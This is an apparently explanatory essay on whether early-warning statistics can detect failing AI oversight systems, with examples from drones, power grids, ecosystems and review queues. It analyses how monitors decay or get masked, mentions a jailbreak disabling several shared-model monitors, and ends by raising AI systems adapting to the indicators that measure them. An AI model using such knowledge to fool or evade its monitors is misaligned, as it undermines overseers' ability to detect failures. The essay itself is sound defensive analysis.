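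The forecasting method compares recent AC1 values with values from healthy flights and with values typical of a loss of control. It then uses Bayes' rule, a formula for updating a probability on new evidence, to estimate the chance that the drone is losing control. It makes this estimate over three time windows at once, lasting 0.3, 1 and 1.5 seconds for one of the drones. If the drone is losing control, abnormal values fill the shortest window first, so that window sets off the first alarm. The method uses the timing of the early alarms to predict when the longest window will set off its own.

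This provided up to 0.9 seconds of warning. Across the four drones, the method detected 90 of the 91 events and raised a false alarm in 5 of the 31 flights that had no loss of control. On the smallest drone, it raised one premature alarm in 49 events, while the best of several neural networks trained for the task raised six. It also needed almost no crash data. When the team replaced the recorded values from one drone's failures with the assumption that AC1 would be between 0.9 and 1, the method still detected all 34 events.

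Alarms raised before the spin began counted as false, so for the 83 spins every correct alarm came after the manoeuvre that caused the failure was under way. The method detected a failure in progress early enough that a controller might still react, which is different from detecting that a working system has become fragile. Van Beers and colleagues leave it to future work to show that a controller can use the warning to prevent the crash.

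The false alarms would also matter more in everyday use, where losing control is rare. If 1 flight in 100 were heading for a loss of control, and the detection and false-alarm rates stayed the same, only about 1 alarm in 17 would be correct. Some false alarms may still be useful. One outdoor drone had only one flight without a flyaway, and the alarm in that flight came during worrying oscillations of a kind that often led to flyaways.

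The flyaways are a tougher test because they happened on two drones that the team had not used to set up the forecaster. It detected all eight, though the team adjusted the detrending and AC1 windows for one drone. The timing forecasts carried over less well, with average errors of about 3.1 seconds on one drone and 0.7 seconds on the other. The team says users need to know roughly how long a failure takes to develop to get useful forecasts.

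### Power grids

A power grid is closer in scale to a large oversight system, with many automatic controllers and human operators working together. Rising demand can also push it to a true fold, where voltage collapses. Other grid failures begin with oscillations that stop dying away, as in the spring example.

Cotilla-Sanchez, Hines and Danforth (2012), in *Predicting Critical Transitions From Time Series Synchrophasor Data*, looked for slowing in measurements taken 30 times a second, a common rate for modern grid sensors. In two simulated grids under rising load, AC1 and variance increased minutes before the collapse. The team then simulated a three-generator grid 120 times and used 100 of the runs to fit a formula for estimating the time left before collapse from AC1, variance and the trends in both. On the other 20 runs, the estimates were good and improved as the collapse approached.

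This forecast assumes that the grid will collapse and predicts only when. All 120 simulations ended in collapse, with load growing by 21% to 27% a minute, so they could not test whether the formula would raise false alarms. The team acknowledged that operators would need to calibrate any alarm on historical data.

The choice of signal also matters. In simulations of three small grids, *Understanding early indicators of critical transitions in power systems from autocorrelation functions* (2013) found that slowing occurred, but AC1 rose early enough to be useful in only a few variables. The variance of voltages where customers draw power was more dependable. *Investigating early warning signs of oscillatory instability in simulated phasor measurements* (2013) also favoured voltage variance, for a grid approaching growing oscillations. The drone researchers prefer AC1, so the best indicator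 may depend on the kind of controlled system.

#### The 1996 blackout

Cotilla-Sanchez and colleagues also reported an apparent success with the blackout of 10 August 1996, when the grid of western North America broke into five parts and 7.5 million customers lost power. They scanned printed charts of about ten minutes of grid frequency, found rising AC1 and variance, and concluded that their formula would have predicted the blackout three minutes ahead.

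That evidence no longer stands. In an erratum on the paper's web page, Cotilla-Sanchez explains that the record most plausibly shows the grid moving away from instability as operators reconnected it, on a different timescale. The correction followed discussions with Martin Heßler, a physicist at the University of Münster who had tried to trace the data's origin. In 2023 Heßler asked the Bonneville Power Administration (2023), which runs much of the grid in the Pacific Northwest, for records that might identify the "unknown dataset". The disturbance report it released, which the 2012 paper cites as the source of its charts, covers outages on 2 and 3 July 1996, not the August blackout.

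The erratum does not affect the simulations. But the supposed warning still circulates, and *Koopman early warning signals for bifurcation and rate-induced tipping* (2026) uses frequency data from the same network as a record of the grid approaching the August blackout. The same indicators gave a convincing result for what was probably a recovery, which is a good reason to check a record's origin and timescale before interpreting a trend in it.

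#### Real events and sudden ones

More recent work on real grid data has had less success. Wu, Lee and Chen (2026), in *TokaMind for Power Grid*, used the trend in AC1 before each of 500 recorded disturbances from 13 US data providers to try to identify the most severe quarter. The F1 score, which combines the share of alarms that are correct with the share of severe events caught, was about 0.34 out of 1. Calling every event severe would have scored 0.40.

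The data were poorly suited to the method. The records lacked the start time of each disturbance, so the team could not be sure that its windows ended before the disturbance began, and background noise differed between providers. Correcting for the differences in noise raised the score to 0.53. AC1 was more useful for deciding which cases to automate. When an AI model classified only the 63% of events with the highest slowing scores and left the rest for people to review, the model's F1 score rose from 0.696 to 0.750. Sorting cases this way could be valuable to an operator, but it does not predict failures.

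A grid can also fail in more than one way. *A Time-to-Boundary Margin for Transient Stability* (2026) proposes slowing as a warning that generators are about to fall out of step. The paper notes that the Iberian grid failure crossed a voltage boundary, which its method does not cover.

There can be very little time to detect a coming collapse, as the Bonneville Power Administration's report on the July 1996 outage shows. On 2 July a power line in Wyoming touched a tree and shut down, as it should have. A protective device on a parallel line misread the fault and shut that line down too. An automatic safety scheme then correctly disconnected two generators to prevent an overload. Voltages began to fall but at first showed no sign of collapse. About 28 seconds later, after more lines had disconnected, the main link between Oregon and California was lost. The 2012 method uses a two-minute window,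 so most of its data would still have come from before the line touched the tree.

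## When do the indicators miss a failure or raise a false alarm?

The indicators can warn of a failure only if the system's recovery slows beforehand, and many failures have other causes. For example, slower recovery could not have warned that a power line in Wyoming was about to touch a tree. *Tipping points in open systems* (Ashwin, Wieczorek and colleagues, 2011) distinguishes three ways a system can tip: conditions can cross a threshold at which the stable state loses its stability, random fluctuations can push the system out of a state that is still stable, or the stable state can move faster than the system can follow. Each can cause a failure alone or in combination with the others. *Quantifying Limits to Detection of Early Warning for Critical Transitions* adds a single large external shock, which is not expected to be predictable from the system's own behaviour.

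The theory predicts slowing when conditions drift gradually towards a threshold. This could happen in oversight, much as in the backlog model, if agents do a little more work every month while review capacity stays the same. The other causes can lead to failure without such a gradual decline.

### Bad luck

Suppose two reviewers fall ill in the same week a faulty software update floods the queue with alarms. The backlog could grow past the point of recovery even though nothing had been getting worse beforehand.

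The recovery rate is a poor guide to this risk. In the backlog model at *p* = 0.40, the standard formula for escape over a ridge gives an average wait of about 9 million years before shocks of strength σ = 0.1 push the backlog past the point of no return. If the shocks are twice as strong, the average wait is about 8 years. AC1 is 0.62 in both cases. Variance would be higher with the stronger shocks, but it would not predict when a run of bad days would push the backlog past that point.

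When a system fails by chance, the excursion that carries it to failure is short compared with the wait before it. Boettiger and Hastings (2013) explain in *No early warning signals for stochastic transitions* that the wait for a large chance excursion grows exponentially with the square of the excursion's size, while its duration grows only with the logarithm of that size. Most of the record before a chance failure therefore looks like normal operation.

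They were replying to John Drake, who had argued that the rise in variance and autocorrelation during the excursion itself could be used to forecast chance transitions. To test this, they simulated a system with only one stable state and selected the runs that happened to stray about 3.6 standard deviations from it. The indicators tended to rise before these deviations too. That system has no second state to tip into, so the rise is a sign of a large fluctuation, whether or not a transition follows.

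It can be very hard to tell afterwards whether a real transition happened by chance. Greenland ice cores record a series of abrupt warmings, called Dansgaard–Oeschger events, during the last ice age. Ditlevsen and Johnsen (2010), in *Tipping points*, found no significant rise in variance and autocorrelation before any of the events they analysed, and concluded that chance fluctuations had caused them. The gaps between events also fit the pattern expected if an event is equally likely at any time, however long ago the last one was.

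By contrast, Cimatoribus, Drijfhout and colleagues (2011), in *Dansgaard-Oeschger events*, found weak warning signs when they considered the events together. They thought a threshold and changing outside conditions explained the events best. *Early-Warning Signals for the onsets of Greenland Interstadials* (2015) reached a conclusion closer to Ditlevsen and Johnsen's, with evidence that the warmings were at least partly due to chance.

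Ditlevsen and Johnsen's claim to have ruled out a threshold looks too strong, because a trend too weak to detect in one noisy record can still show up across many. The operator of an oversight system will usually have one record and perhaps one serious failure, so the absence of a warning will not show whether the system's recovery was slowing.

### Change that outruns correction

Suppose a developer keeps retraining a monitor to recognise what its agents do. The agents' behaviour moves away from the monitor's training data by *r* points a month, and retraining closes the gap *g* at a rate λ:

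dg/dt = r − λg

The gap settles at *r*/λ. With λ at 0.5 per month and *r* at 4 points per month, it settles at 8 points. If new models arrive faster and *r* rises to 6, the gap grows toward 12. Suppose that beyond 10 points the monitor mislabels so many cases that retraining on its labels no longer helps. The monitor then fails as the gap passes 10, even though λ stays at 0.5 until that point. AC1 measured around the moving average would not change either.

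Ashwin and colleagues use a model of this kind and call the limiting distance (10 points here) the tipping radius. They show that a system can tip this way without noise, and without conditions crossing a threshold that would cause tipping if they changed slowly.

The rule that *r*/λ must stay below the tipping radius can set the speed limit too high, because the pull back towards the stable state often weakens with distance. In one example, where a ridge lies on one side of the stable state, using the distance to the ridge as the radius gives a limit four times the true one.

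The same example allows for some warning. If the system is following a state that moves at a steady speed, its recovery rate around that state is proportional to the square root of the margin remaining below the speed limit, so the rate has halved by the time the speed reaches three quarters of the limit. An analyst might detect this slowing recovery if the pace of change crept up, but a developer that went from half-yearly to quarterly releases could skip the gradual slowing. In either case, it would be simpler to measure the gap, for instance by testing the current monitor on the newest agent.

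### Shocks, and thresholds without slowing

A sudden shock could come from a published jailbreak, a prompt that bypasses a model's safeguards. If several monitors run on the same underlying model, one jailbreak might disable them all within an hour, however quickly they had been recovering from ordinary faults. Slowing can still be relevant, because a smaller shock is enough to tip a system near a fold. But an indicator that shows which of two periods is more vulnerable can't predict when somebody will publish a jailbreak.

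Some systems cross a real threshold without slowing down first. Hastings and Wysham (2010), in *Regime shifts in ecological systems can occur with no warning*, argue that the ball-and-valley picture fails for many ecological systems because the equations describing those systems, combined with environmental noise, do not produce a smooth landscape. The usual indicators may not appear when the landscape isn't smooth.

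*Early warning signals* (Boettiger, Ross and Hastings, 2013) describes one of Hastings and Wysham's simulations, in which three species in a food chain move between six patches of habitat. Their numbers fluctuate chaotically (irregularly even without noise), but all three persist. A small increase in the randomness of the environment then wipes out the top predator. Neither the variance nor the skewness of any population changes as the system approaches this threshold.

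The indicators can even move the wrong way. In another model that Boettiger and colleagues review, predation gradually increases on a prey population with chaotic dynamics. The population's variance falls as the prey near extinction, so an analyst expecting a rise would conclude that the population was getting safer.

An oversight stack might resemble these models if its normal state were never steady, for example if alarm thresholds, staffing and agents' retries kept changing in response to one another. Nobody appears to have checked whether any real stack behaves like this. An operator could at least see whether the workload settles during quiet periods, since the standard formulas assume it would settle if the shocks stopped.

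### When the shocks change

False alarms often come from changes in the disturbances. Variance rises when shocks get stronger, so Ditlevsen and Johnsen require both variance and autocorrelation to rise before anyone infers an approaching threshold. In the standard formulas, variance divided by recovery time is σ²/2, where σ is the strength of the shocks, so variance and recovery time must rise in proportion if that strength stays the same.

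Ditlevsen and Johnsen criticize the earlier study of eight ancient climate changes for relying on rising autocorrelation as a sign of slowing recovery. If recovery slowed while variance stayed flat, the shocks must have weakened at just the right rate, which they regard as fine tuning. This objection is reasonable for the climate but less convincing for oversight, where staff may respond to trouble by limiting what agents can do, which would weaken the shocks just as recovery slowed. Requiring both autocorrelation and variance to rise reduces false alarms but misses some failures.

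Both signals can rise even when recovery has not changed. The formulas assume that each shock is independent of the last, but software faults often cause a series of related shocks. One faulty update can send bad cases to a review queue for hours or days until someone fixes it. In the backlog model at *p* = 0.30, if such disturbances keep their typical size but last about a day instead of half a day, AC1 rises from 0.68 to 0.79 and variance rises by 58%. An analyst using the standard formula would conclude that λ had dropped from 0.38 to 0.23 per day, although its true value was 0.72 throughout.

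This calculation uses an invented model, but correlated noise also occurs in real records. Proverbio and colleagues give it as one reason the indicators performed poorly on hive temperatures. Unlike a beekeeper, an oversight team can log the faults that arrive as well as the backlog they leave. If the arrivals have become more clustered, that could explain a warning without any loss of resilience.

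### Slowing that leads nowhere

A real slowdown in recovery can also occur without a collapse following it. Kéfi, Dakos and colleagues (2013) demonstrated this in *Early warning signals also precede non-catastrophic transitions*, using a standard model of grazed vegetation. They increased grazing in three cases that differed only in *K*, the amount of vegetation the land could support. With *K* at 10, the vegetation collapsed at a fold. At 5.2 it fell steeply but continuously, and at 2 it declined smoothly without any threshold. Variance and autocorrelation rose in all three cases, though less steeply when *K* was 2.

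In the smooth case, solving the published equations for *K* = 2 gives a recovery rate that falls from 1.0 without grazing to 0.5 at a grazing rate of 1, then rises again as grazing increases further. With one measurement per unit of time, AC1 would rise from 0.37 to 0.61. This is a larger rise than in the backlog model between *p* = 0.30 and 0.40, where the system is actually approaching a fold.

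Proverbio and colleagues place smooth changes without a threshold outside the theory behind the indicators. This is correct in that the recovery rate never reaches zero during such changes. But an analyst with a finite record sees only that the rate is falling and can't tell where it will stop.

Kéfi and colleagues found similar rises in the indicators before a transcritical bifurcation and before the onset of oscillations. They suggest telling these apart by looking at the state of the system, since a population dwindling to zero and swings that take longer and longer to die away are both visible in advance. Before a fold, the state usually changes too little to notice.

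They also argue that slower recovery is still a useful general sign that a system is becoming more sensitive to disturbance. Whether an oversight team should count such an alarm as false depends on what the team does next. If the team looks for the cause, a smooth loss of capacity is worth finding. But it would be a mistake to shut down a deployment because collapse seems imminent if recovery had slowed only because managers moved some reviewers to other work during a quiet month.

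### Studying only the collapses

*Early Warning Signals and the Prosecutor's Fallacy* (Boettiger and Hastings, 2012) shows that testing the indicators on the records of systems known to have collapsed produces false successes.

The name comes from a misuse of probability in court. In a 1968 California case, the prosecution's expert calculated that a random person had less than a 1 in 12 million chance of matching the description of the culprit. The lower courts convicted a man who matched, but the state's Supreme Court reversed the decision. In a city of millions, several people might match, so a small chance that a random innocent person matches doesn't imply a small chance that a matching person is innocent.

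Boettiger and Hastings simulated a population that recovers if it stays above a certain size and dies out below it. They held conditions constant, so no threshold was approaching. Some populations eventually died out by chance anyway, and they collected 266 of these cases. In the 500 measurements before each collapse, variance and autocorrelation were more likely to show a rising trend than in the simulations as a whole.

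Looking only at populations that died out creates a rising trend in the indicators. A population that drifts a little way towards the danger line usually gets pulled back. To die out, it has to take many steps in the same direction in quick succession, and such a run makes neighbouring measurements more alike and spreads the values out. If the run fills enough of the last window, both indicators rise.

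Cutting off the end of each record would remove the problem only if the analyst knew where the fatal run began. That requires knowing the population's resting size, which itself moves if a real threshold is approaching. Boettiger and Hastings got better results with a stricter test. They fitted a model of a system drifting towards a fold and found no significant drift in any of the 266 cases, although they caution that this method may also be subject to the bias.

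Investigators reviewing AI oversight incidents could easily make the same mistake. After a monitor fails, they pull the logs from the preceding weeks and find that AC1 was climbing. To tell whether the climb was a warning sign, they would also need logs from weeks that ended well, including weeks when the backlog grew alarmingly and then recovered. Many companies keep detailed records only of incidents, which would make the comparison impossible. Experiments that follow every copy of a system from the start avoid this problem, which is one more reason to give the yeast results more weight than a historical case in which the indicators seemed to work.

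### Rare failures make most alarms false

When failures are rare, even a fairly good indicator will give mostly false alarms. Suppose an oversight team checks its indicator every week, and 2% of weeks end in a serious failure. The indicator raises an alarm before 80% of the failures, and also in 20% of the weeks without a failure. About 92% of its alarms would then be false. These invented figures are more favourable than most of the field results from lakes and hives.

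Out of 1,000 weeks, 20 end in failure, and the indicator catches 16 of them. It also raises 196 false alarms in the other 980. Only 16 of the 212 alarms, or about 7.5%, are correct. For half of the alarms to be correct, the false-alarm rate would have to fall from 20% to about 1.6%.

An alarm still has some value in this example. The chance of failure is 7.5% after an alarm and about 0.5% without one, compared with 2% overall. If an investigation always prevents the failure, following every alarm is worthwhile as long as a failure is more than about 13 times as bad as an investigation. A quick look at the review queue would easily meet that condition, but a two-week halt in training might not. This fits Alvarez-Martinez and Miramontes's advice to treat the indicators as estimates of changing resilience rather than predictions of imminent collapse.

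Waiting for a second alarm helps less than it would if the two alarms were independent. In that case, about a quarter of double alarms would be right. But successive sliding windows overlap, so a false alarm one week makes another much more likely the next.

The team also can't fix the problem by choosing a stricter alarm threshold, at least with the simplest indicators. *Quantifying Limits* simulated data from models fitted to each of three records and measured how many crashes each method would catch if the analyst accepted false alarms in 5% of stable cases. The table shows the results for the trend in variance and for the paper's own method, which compares two fitted models. The columns for correct alarms apply the same 2% failure rate as above and are not part of the study.

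| Record | Crashes caught by variance | Variance alarms that are right | Crashes caught by model comparison | Model alarms that are right |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Simulated population | 25% | 9% | 61% | 20% |
| Water fleas | 5% | 2% | 34% | 12% |
| Ancient climate | 5% | 2% | 100% | 29% |

For the water fleas and the climate record, an alarm based on variance would barely change the estimated chance of failure. Setting the threshold low enough to catch 90% of crashes raised the false-alarm rate for variance to between 49% and 93%.

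Comparing models perfectly separated the two sets of simulations for the climate record, which had 121 data points. But the method only had to choose between the two models that had generated those simulations. A real system that matched neither model would be harder to classify.

### How much data is enough?

Finally, the indicators can miss a failure when slowing does occur but the record is too short to reveal it. We can roughly estimate how much data an analyst would need by applying standard statistical formulas to the backlog model's invented numbers. No study has reported these figures for oversight.

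Suppose the analyst compares AC1 in two separate windows of daily measurements to detect the drop in λ from 0.72 at *p* = 0.30 to 0.48 at *p* = 0.40. To have a 5% chance of reporting a change that didn't happen and an 80% chance of detecting one that did, the true difference in AC1 must be about 2.8 times the standard error of the measured difference.

An AC1 estimated from *n* measurements has a variance of roughly (1 − AC1²)/n. AC1 is 0.487 in the healthy window and 0.619 in the weaker one, so the number of measurements needed in each is

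n = 2.8² × [(1 − 0.487²) + (1 − 0.619²)] / (0.619 − 0.487)² ≈ 620

That is 620 days per window, during which conditions must stay the same.

Measuring more often helps only up to a point. Ten measurements a day would reduce each window to about 350 days. With continuous measurement, the variance of the estimated λ is about 2λ/T for a window of length *T*, which gives

T = 2.8² × 2 × (0.72 + 0.48) / (0.72 − 0.48)² ≈ 330 days

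Sampling more often can't shorten the required window, because readings taken close together mostly repeat the same information. The amount of information depends on how many times the system has had a chance to recover. In the model, a healthy system recovers in about 1.4 days, and each window has to cover about 235 of these recovery times, or roughly 330 days.

That figure makes it possible to translate the result to layers of oversight that work at different speeds:

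| Healthy recovery time | Length of each window, with continuous measurement |
|---|---|
| 1 minute | 4 hours |
| 1 hour | 10 days |
| 1.4 days (the backlog model) | 330 days |
| 5.8 months | 110 years |

The last row is meant to represent the slow loop in which developers find a kind of misbehaviour and train it out of later models. If known misbehaviour halves about every four months, as EleutherAI estimates, the recovery time is 4/ln 2, or 5.8 months. The half-life ranged from about two and a half to four and a half months across the five Anthropic model reports behind that estimate, so the window would be between 70 and 130 years.

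The half-life is only a rough proxy for recovery time. It comes from audit scores rather than rates of misbehaviour, and it measures a decline across successive models rather than one unchanged system's return to normal after a disturbance. But the conclusion would hold even if the true recovery time were ten times shorter, because each window would still last 11 years, while developers replace their major models about every six months.

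A bigger loss of resilience is easier to detect. Detecting a fall in λ from 0.72 to 0.18, which is close to the threshold, would take windows of about 50 days in the backlog model and about 17 years for the slow loop. These figures are less reliable because the system recovers more slowly at the lower λ, so the second window would span only about nine recovery times. An analyst who waited for a change that large would also have much less time left to act.

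Watching many copies at once could shorten the wait, as it did in the yeast experiment. Ten independent review queues would provide the same amount of information as one in about a tenth of the time. But a developer's thousands of parallel agent sessions are not independent if they share a monitor, a team of reviewers and a bad software update. The slow loop may have only one copy per company.

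## Can self-correction hide the loss of resilience?

People who manage fisheries, lakes or review queues usually want steady results, so they correct deviations. These corrections can use up reserves that the system will need in a crisis, and can remove the fluctuations that early-warning indicators measure.

*Allowing variance may enlarge the safe operating space for exploited ecosystems* (Carpenter, Brock and colleagues, 2015) studies this problem with computer models of three ecosystems. The first is Lake Mendota in Wisconsin, which in the model stays clear if less than 1.47 grams of phosphorus per square metre enter it each year, and turns permanently murky above 1.84 grams. The second is a fish population that collapses under heavy harvesting, and the third is a grassland that woody plants take over if ranchers keep too many cattle.

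In each model, an imaginary manager tries to even out ups and downs over a few years. At the lake, a sewage plant adjusts its discharge slightly to counter recent highs and lows. In the fishery, the manager either dampens environmental shocks directly or adjusts the catch. On the grassland, the manager controls the woody plants to keep the amount of grass steady.

Short-term swings shrank in all three models, but long-term swings grew, and the ecosystems collapsed at lower levels of pollution, harvesting or grazing than without the smoothing. The lake result is the most striking because the manager changed only the pattern of the shocks, not the underlying rate of pollution. In the version of the fishery model where the manager adjusted the catch, the average harvest also rose a little, which contributed to the collapse. Managing the grassland for more short-term and less long-term variation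 kept grass plentiful at every number of cattle tested.

Engineers call this trade-off the waterbed effect, because pushing variance down at some frequencies makes it rise at others. In linear control systems, the logarithm of the variance, summed over all frequencies, stays constant. Suppose the variance starts out equal at all frequencies, and a controller cuts it by half across the faster half of them. If the increase spreads evenly over the slower half, the variance there doubles, and the total rises by a quarter. Slow swings are also more dangerous near a threshold. A lake, for example, can absorb one bad year between good ones more easily than five bad years in a row.

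Carpenter and colleagues caution that their results come from a "limited family of ecosystem models", and that no law as clear as the linear one exists for systems with thresholds. *Should I stay or should I go?* found a similar trade-off in a model of hunter-gatherers who keep their food supply steady by moving between habitats. This adds some support, but only from another model.

A steady oversight system can be resilient. The variance, V = σ²/(2λ), falls if recovery (λ) gets faster or if the shocks (σ) get weaker. Hiring more reviewers speeds up recovery, so the steadier queue that results is a sign of resilience. Postponing difficult cases until a quiet week makes the queue look just as steady without adding capacity.

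Smoothing also interferes with the resilience indicators. If it removes fast swings and leaves slow ones, variance can fall while AC1 rises, even though the system recovers from a disturbance as quickly as before. Carpenter and colleagues therefore list the loss of these indicators among the drawbacks of controlling variance. Another is that managers learn less about how the system behaves under different conditions.

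### Correction with a limit

*The "Problem" of Automation* (Norman, 1989) describes how an engine on a China Airlines Boeing 747 gradually lost power in 1985. The autopilot compensated for the uneven thrust until it no longer could, and the plane then rolled and fell more than 30,000 feet before the crew regained control. *Basic Patterns in How Adaptive Systems Fail* (Woods and Branlat) calls this pattern decompensation, in which a system exhausts its capacity to adapt as disturbances mount. Norman recommends that automation continually give its operators feedback. On the 747, that could have meant a warning that the autopilot was correcting more and more.

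A review queue can run out of spare capacity in the same way. The standard model for a queue with one reviewer is called M/M/1. Cases arrive at random, independently of one another, and the time each review takes is also random. The load is the arrival rate divided by the rate at which the reviewer can work. At a load ρ, the average number of cases waiting or under review is ρ/(1 − ρ). Nguyen, Varma and Maguluri (2025), in *Finite-Time Behavior of the Erlang-C Model*, give the recovery rate as

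λ = (1 − √ρ)²

per average review time. Its inverse is the recovery time, which queueing theorists call the relaxation time. The last column of the table converts it to working days of eight hours, assuming that a review takes 10 minutes on average:

| Load | Cases reviewed eventually | Average number of cases | Relaxation time, in reviews | Relaxation time, in working days |
|---|---|---|---|---|
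| 60% | 100% | 1.5 | 20 | 0.4 |
| 80% | 100% | 4 | 90 | 1.9 |
| 95% | 100% | 19 | 1,560 | 32 |

The reviewer gets to every case at all three loads, so a report on the share of cases reviewed would show no change. Between 60% and 95% load, the average number of cases grows about 13-fold, while the relaxation time grows almost 80-fold.

The number of reviews completed each day would not help either. Once this kind of queue has settled, cases leave it with the same random timing as they arrive (Burke's theorem, a standard result in queueing theory). One day's count is therefore uncorrelated with the next (AC1 is zero) at every load below 100%. But the variance of the number of cases in the queue rises from 3.75 at 60% load to 20 at 80% and 380 at 95%. An analyst could therefore get no signal or a very strong one from the same queue, depending on which number the team records.

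A manager who knows how many cases the reviewer can handle doesn't need either statistic, because the load is arrivals divided by capacity. The statistics are useful only when capacity is uncertain, for example because cases are getting harder.

Large teams can hide a loss of resilience for longer. Nguyen and colleagues show that a pool of *n* reviewers recovers quickly until there is enough work to keep about *n* − √*n* of them busy, and then recovery slows sharply. For 400 reviewers, that point is 380, or 95% load. Their large-team formulas give a relaxation time for this pool of about the length of one review at 80% load, 4 reviews at 95% and 100 at 99%. The pool is much safer than a single reviewer at the same load, but its recovery slows very little until most of its spare capacity is gone.

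Where cases pass through several stages of review, the busiest stage has the most effect on how quickly the system recovers. *Series Jackson networks and non-crossing probabilities* (2008) proves that in a chain of such queues, a single bottleneck determines the relaxation time. Three stages at 60%, 80% and 95% load would recover about as slowly as the 95% stage alone. The theorem does not describe most AI oversight stacks exactly, because they send only suspicious cases to the next stage, but it is still a good reason to look for the bottleneck instead of averaging over the stages.

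### A weak layer behind strong ones

Reserves can also be layers of checks that usually have little to do. Suppose three independent layers check each action, and each misses 10% of faults. Together they miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1, or 1 in 1,000 faults. If one layer decays until it misses 50%, the three layers together miss 5 in 1,000. Real monitors tend to share errors, so both rates would probably be higher.

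This decline is hard to see when faults are rare. With 200 faults a year, the expected number of escapes rises from 0.2 to 1 a year, and there is still a 37% chance that none escape. To have an 80% chance of noticing the change, with at most a 5% chance of a false alarm, an analyst would need to observe about 1,100 faults, which would take five and a half years. Even this assumes that somebody eventually discovers every escaped fault.

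The loss matters more if another layer fails. If one layer of the healthy stack failed completely, 1 fault in 100 would get through. If one of the two remaining layers had already decayed, 1 in 20 would get through.

The records of individual layers can reveal much more than the total. The table shows what each layer would catch in an average year with 200 faults:

| | All layers healthy | First layer misses 50% | Last layer misses 50% |
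|---|---|---|---|
| Caught by the first layer | 180 | 100 | 180 |
| Caught by the second layer | 18 | 90 | 18 |
| Caught by the third layer | 1.8 | 9 | 1 |
| Escaped | 0.2 | 1 | 1 |

If the first layer decays, the second catches five times as many faults, which anyone keeping separate records for each layer would notice within months. Decay in the last layer is almost invisible, because only about two faults a year reach it and no later layer catches what it misses.

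Planted tests can solve this problem by sending known faults directly to one layer. Eight faults are enough to distinguish a healthy layer that misses 10% of them from a decayed one that misses 50%. If the team raises the alarm when the layer misses at least three of the eight, it will detect the decayed layer 86% of the time and raise a false alarm for the healthy one 4% of the time.

Looking for slower recovery may not reveal this kind of decay. Each layer in the example either catches a fault or misses it, and it can start missing more faults without taking longer to recover from a disturbance. AC1 might change if the missed faults created extra work, but that doesn't follow from the arithmetic.

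### When maintenance moves the baseline

Oversight teams retrain monitors, move alarm thresholds and replace models. These changes may improve oversight, but they also alter the records analysts use to calculate the indicators.

Scientists who monitor vegetation from space have the same problem when one satellite replaces another. In *Reliability of resilience estimation based on multi-instrument time series*, Smith, Zotta and colleagues (2023) simulated 30 years of vegetation measurements from a changing mix of five satellites. They kept the resilience of the simulated vegetation constant, but AC1 and variance still changed because some satellites gave noisier readings. Extra measurement noise raises variance and lowers AC1, since the error in one reading is unrelated to the error in the next.

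The backlog model shows how large this effect could be. Suppose *p* stays at 0.30 while retraining cuts the variance of the random errors in a monitor's backlog estimates from σ² to 0.2σ². The recovery rate stays at 0.72, but the AC1 of the estimates rises from 0.20 to 0.38. With the old monitor, an increase in *p* to 0.40 would have raised AC1 only to 0.32, so the improved monitor would cause a false alarm.

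A monitor that gets noisier could hide real slowing. If its error variance grew from σ² to about 2.2σ² while *p* rose from 0.30 to 0.40, AC1 would stay at 0.20.

Smith and colleagues suggest checking whether AC1 and variance move together, since a change in measurement noise pushes them in opposite directions. This check would catch the false alarm in the retraining example, where the variance of the estimates falls from 1.69σ² to 0.89σ².

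It would not catch a sudden shift in the backlog's normal level, such as a new agent model might cause. Suppose the backlog has an AC1 of 0.49 and its average jumps by two standard deviations halfway through a window. Without detrending, the variance doubles and AC1 rises to about 0.74, just as if recovery had slowed. Smooth detrending would reduce the effect but not remove it, because the trend it subtracts turns the sharp step into a gradual slope.

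Agreement between the indicators can also be misleading because the recovery rates estimated from them are not independent. Analysts sometimes estimate the recovery rate from both AC1 and variance, and treat a match as confirmation. Liu, Morr and colleagues (2026), in *Data gaps and outliers distort critical-slowing-down-based resilience indicators*, point out that the variance method needs an estimate of the strength of the shocks, which it gets from the same calculation as AC1. In a record without gaps, how closely the two estimates match depends mainly on the size of the first data point, and they can match even for a series of random numbers.

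Maintenance also tends to leave gaps and outliers in the data, for example when a monitor goes offline or a faulty update causes a day of false alarms. Liu and colleagues added both to simulated records and found that gaps made the two estimates agree less, while large outliers lowered AC1 and made the system look more resilient than it was. In a 100-day record, one isolated day ten standard deviations from normal would double the variance and roughly halve AC1. Deleting that day creates a gap, and filling the gap by interpolation can create false correlation. Liu and colleagues recommend comparing the indicators with how fast the system actually recovers from large disturbances.

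Moving an alarm threshold is different because it can change the review queue's real recovery rate. Suppose a reviewer who can handle 100 cases a day receives 95, and the team raises the threshold so that only 80 arrive. The queue's relaxation time falls from 1,560 reviews to 90. The queue is more resilient, but the oversight system may be worse, because some of the 15 cases a day that no longer reach the reviewer could be serious.

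### Keeping a usable record

One remedy is to analyse only the periods between updates. This could work for a layer that normally recovers in an hour, which needs two windows of about 10 days by the earlier estimate. But the backlog model's 330-day windows are longer than the usual gap between major model replacements. If staff adjust alarm thresholds every week, even the fast layer won't have a long enough undisturbed record.

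A frozen reference monitor avoids some of these interruptions. The team keeps one version of a monitor unchanged and runs it on a sample of current activity alongside the version the team relies on. A trend in the reference monitor's results then can't come from retraining the monitor. Smith and colleagues likewise prefer records from a single instrument when available.

Running the old monitor as a reference takes extra computing, and it will make more mistakes as agents change. Those mistakes could lower AC1 and hide a slowdown. The team will eventually have to replace the old monitor and should run it alongside the new one for a while. Matching their average scores is not enough, because their variance and AC1 can still differ.

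Software has an advantage over satellites here, since a team can run a new monitor on old transcripts to see how the earlier record would have looked. But this requires storing large amounts of possibly sensitive data, and it can't recreate the human workload, because the new monitor would have sent reviewers different cases.

Keeping a separate record for each layer helps to locate a weakness and avoids a problem with averaging. Smith and colleagues found that averaging the indicators from many records worsened the bias from changing satellites, because the natural fluctuations in individual records cancelled out while the satellites' effect, which all the records shared, remained. An average over many review queues could similarly reflect little more than the dates of software updates. However, separate records produce more false alarms. If each of three independent layers has a 5% chance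 of a false alarm at every check, the chance of at least one is 14%.

The team can track effort as well as outcomes, as the drone researchers did when they measured rotor speed instead of flight path. Useful measures include the number of cases waiting, reviewers' overtime, the time spent on each case and the share of faults that only later layers catch. Collecting this data takes work, and staff may object to having their time measured.

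Effort can also be ambiguous. Overtime may rise because more people are using the AI system, and reviews may get faster because reviewers have better tools or because they have stopped reading carefully. Giving reviewers test cases with planted faults can help distinguish the last two, since careless reviewers will miss more of the faults.

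## What if the overseen system adapts to the indicator?

Capable AI models are increasingly able to react to being measured, unlike lakes and drones. An indicator that works on a lake might therefore fail on an AI system that changes its behaviour in response. Financial markets are a partial precedent because traders study market statistics and react to them, and because markets have long records that include several famous collapses.

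### Crashes without slowing

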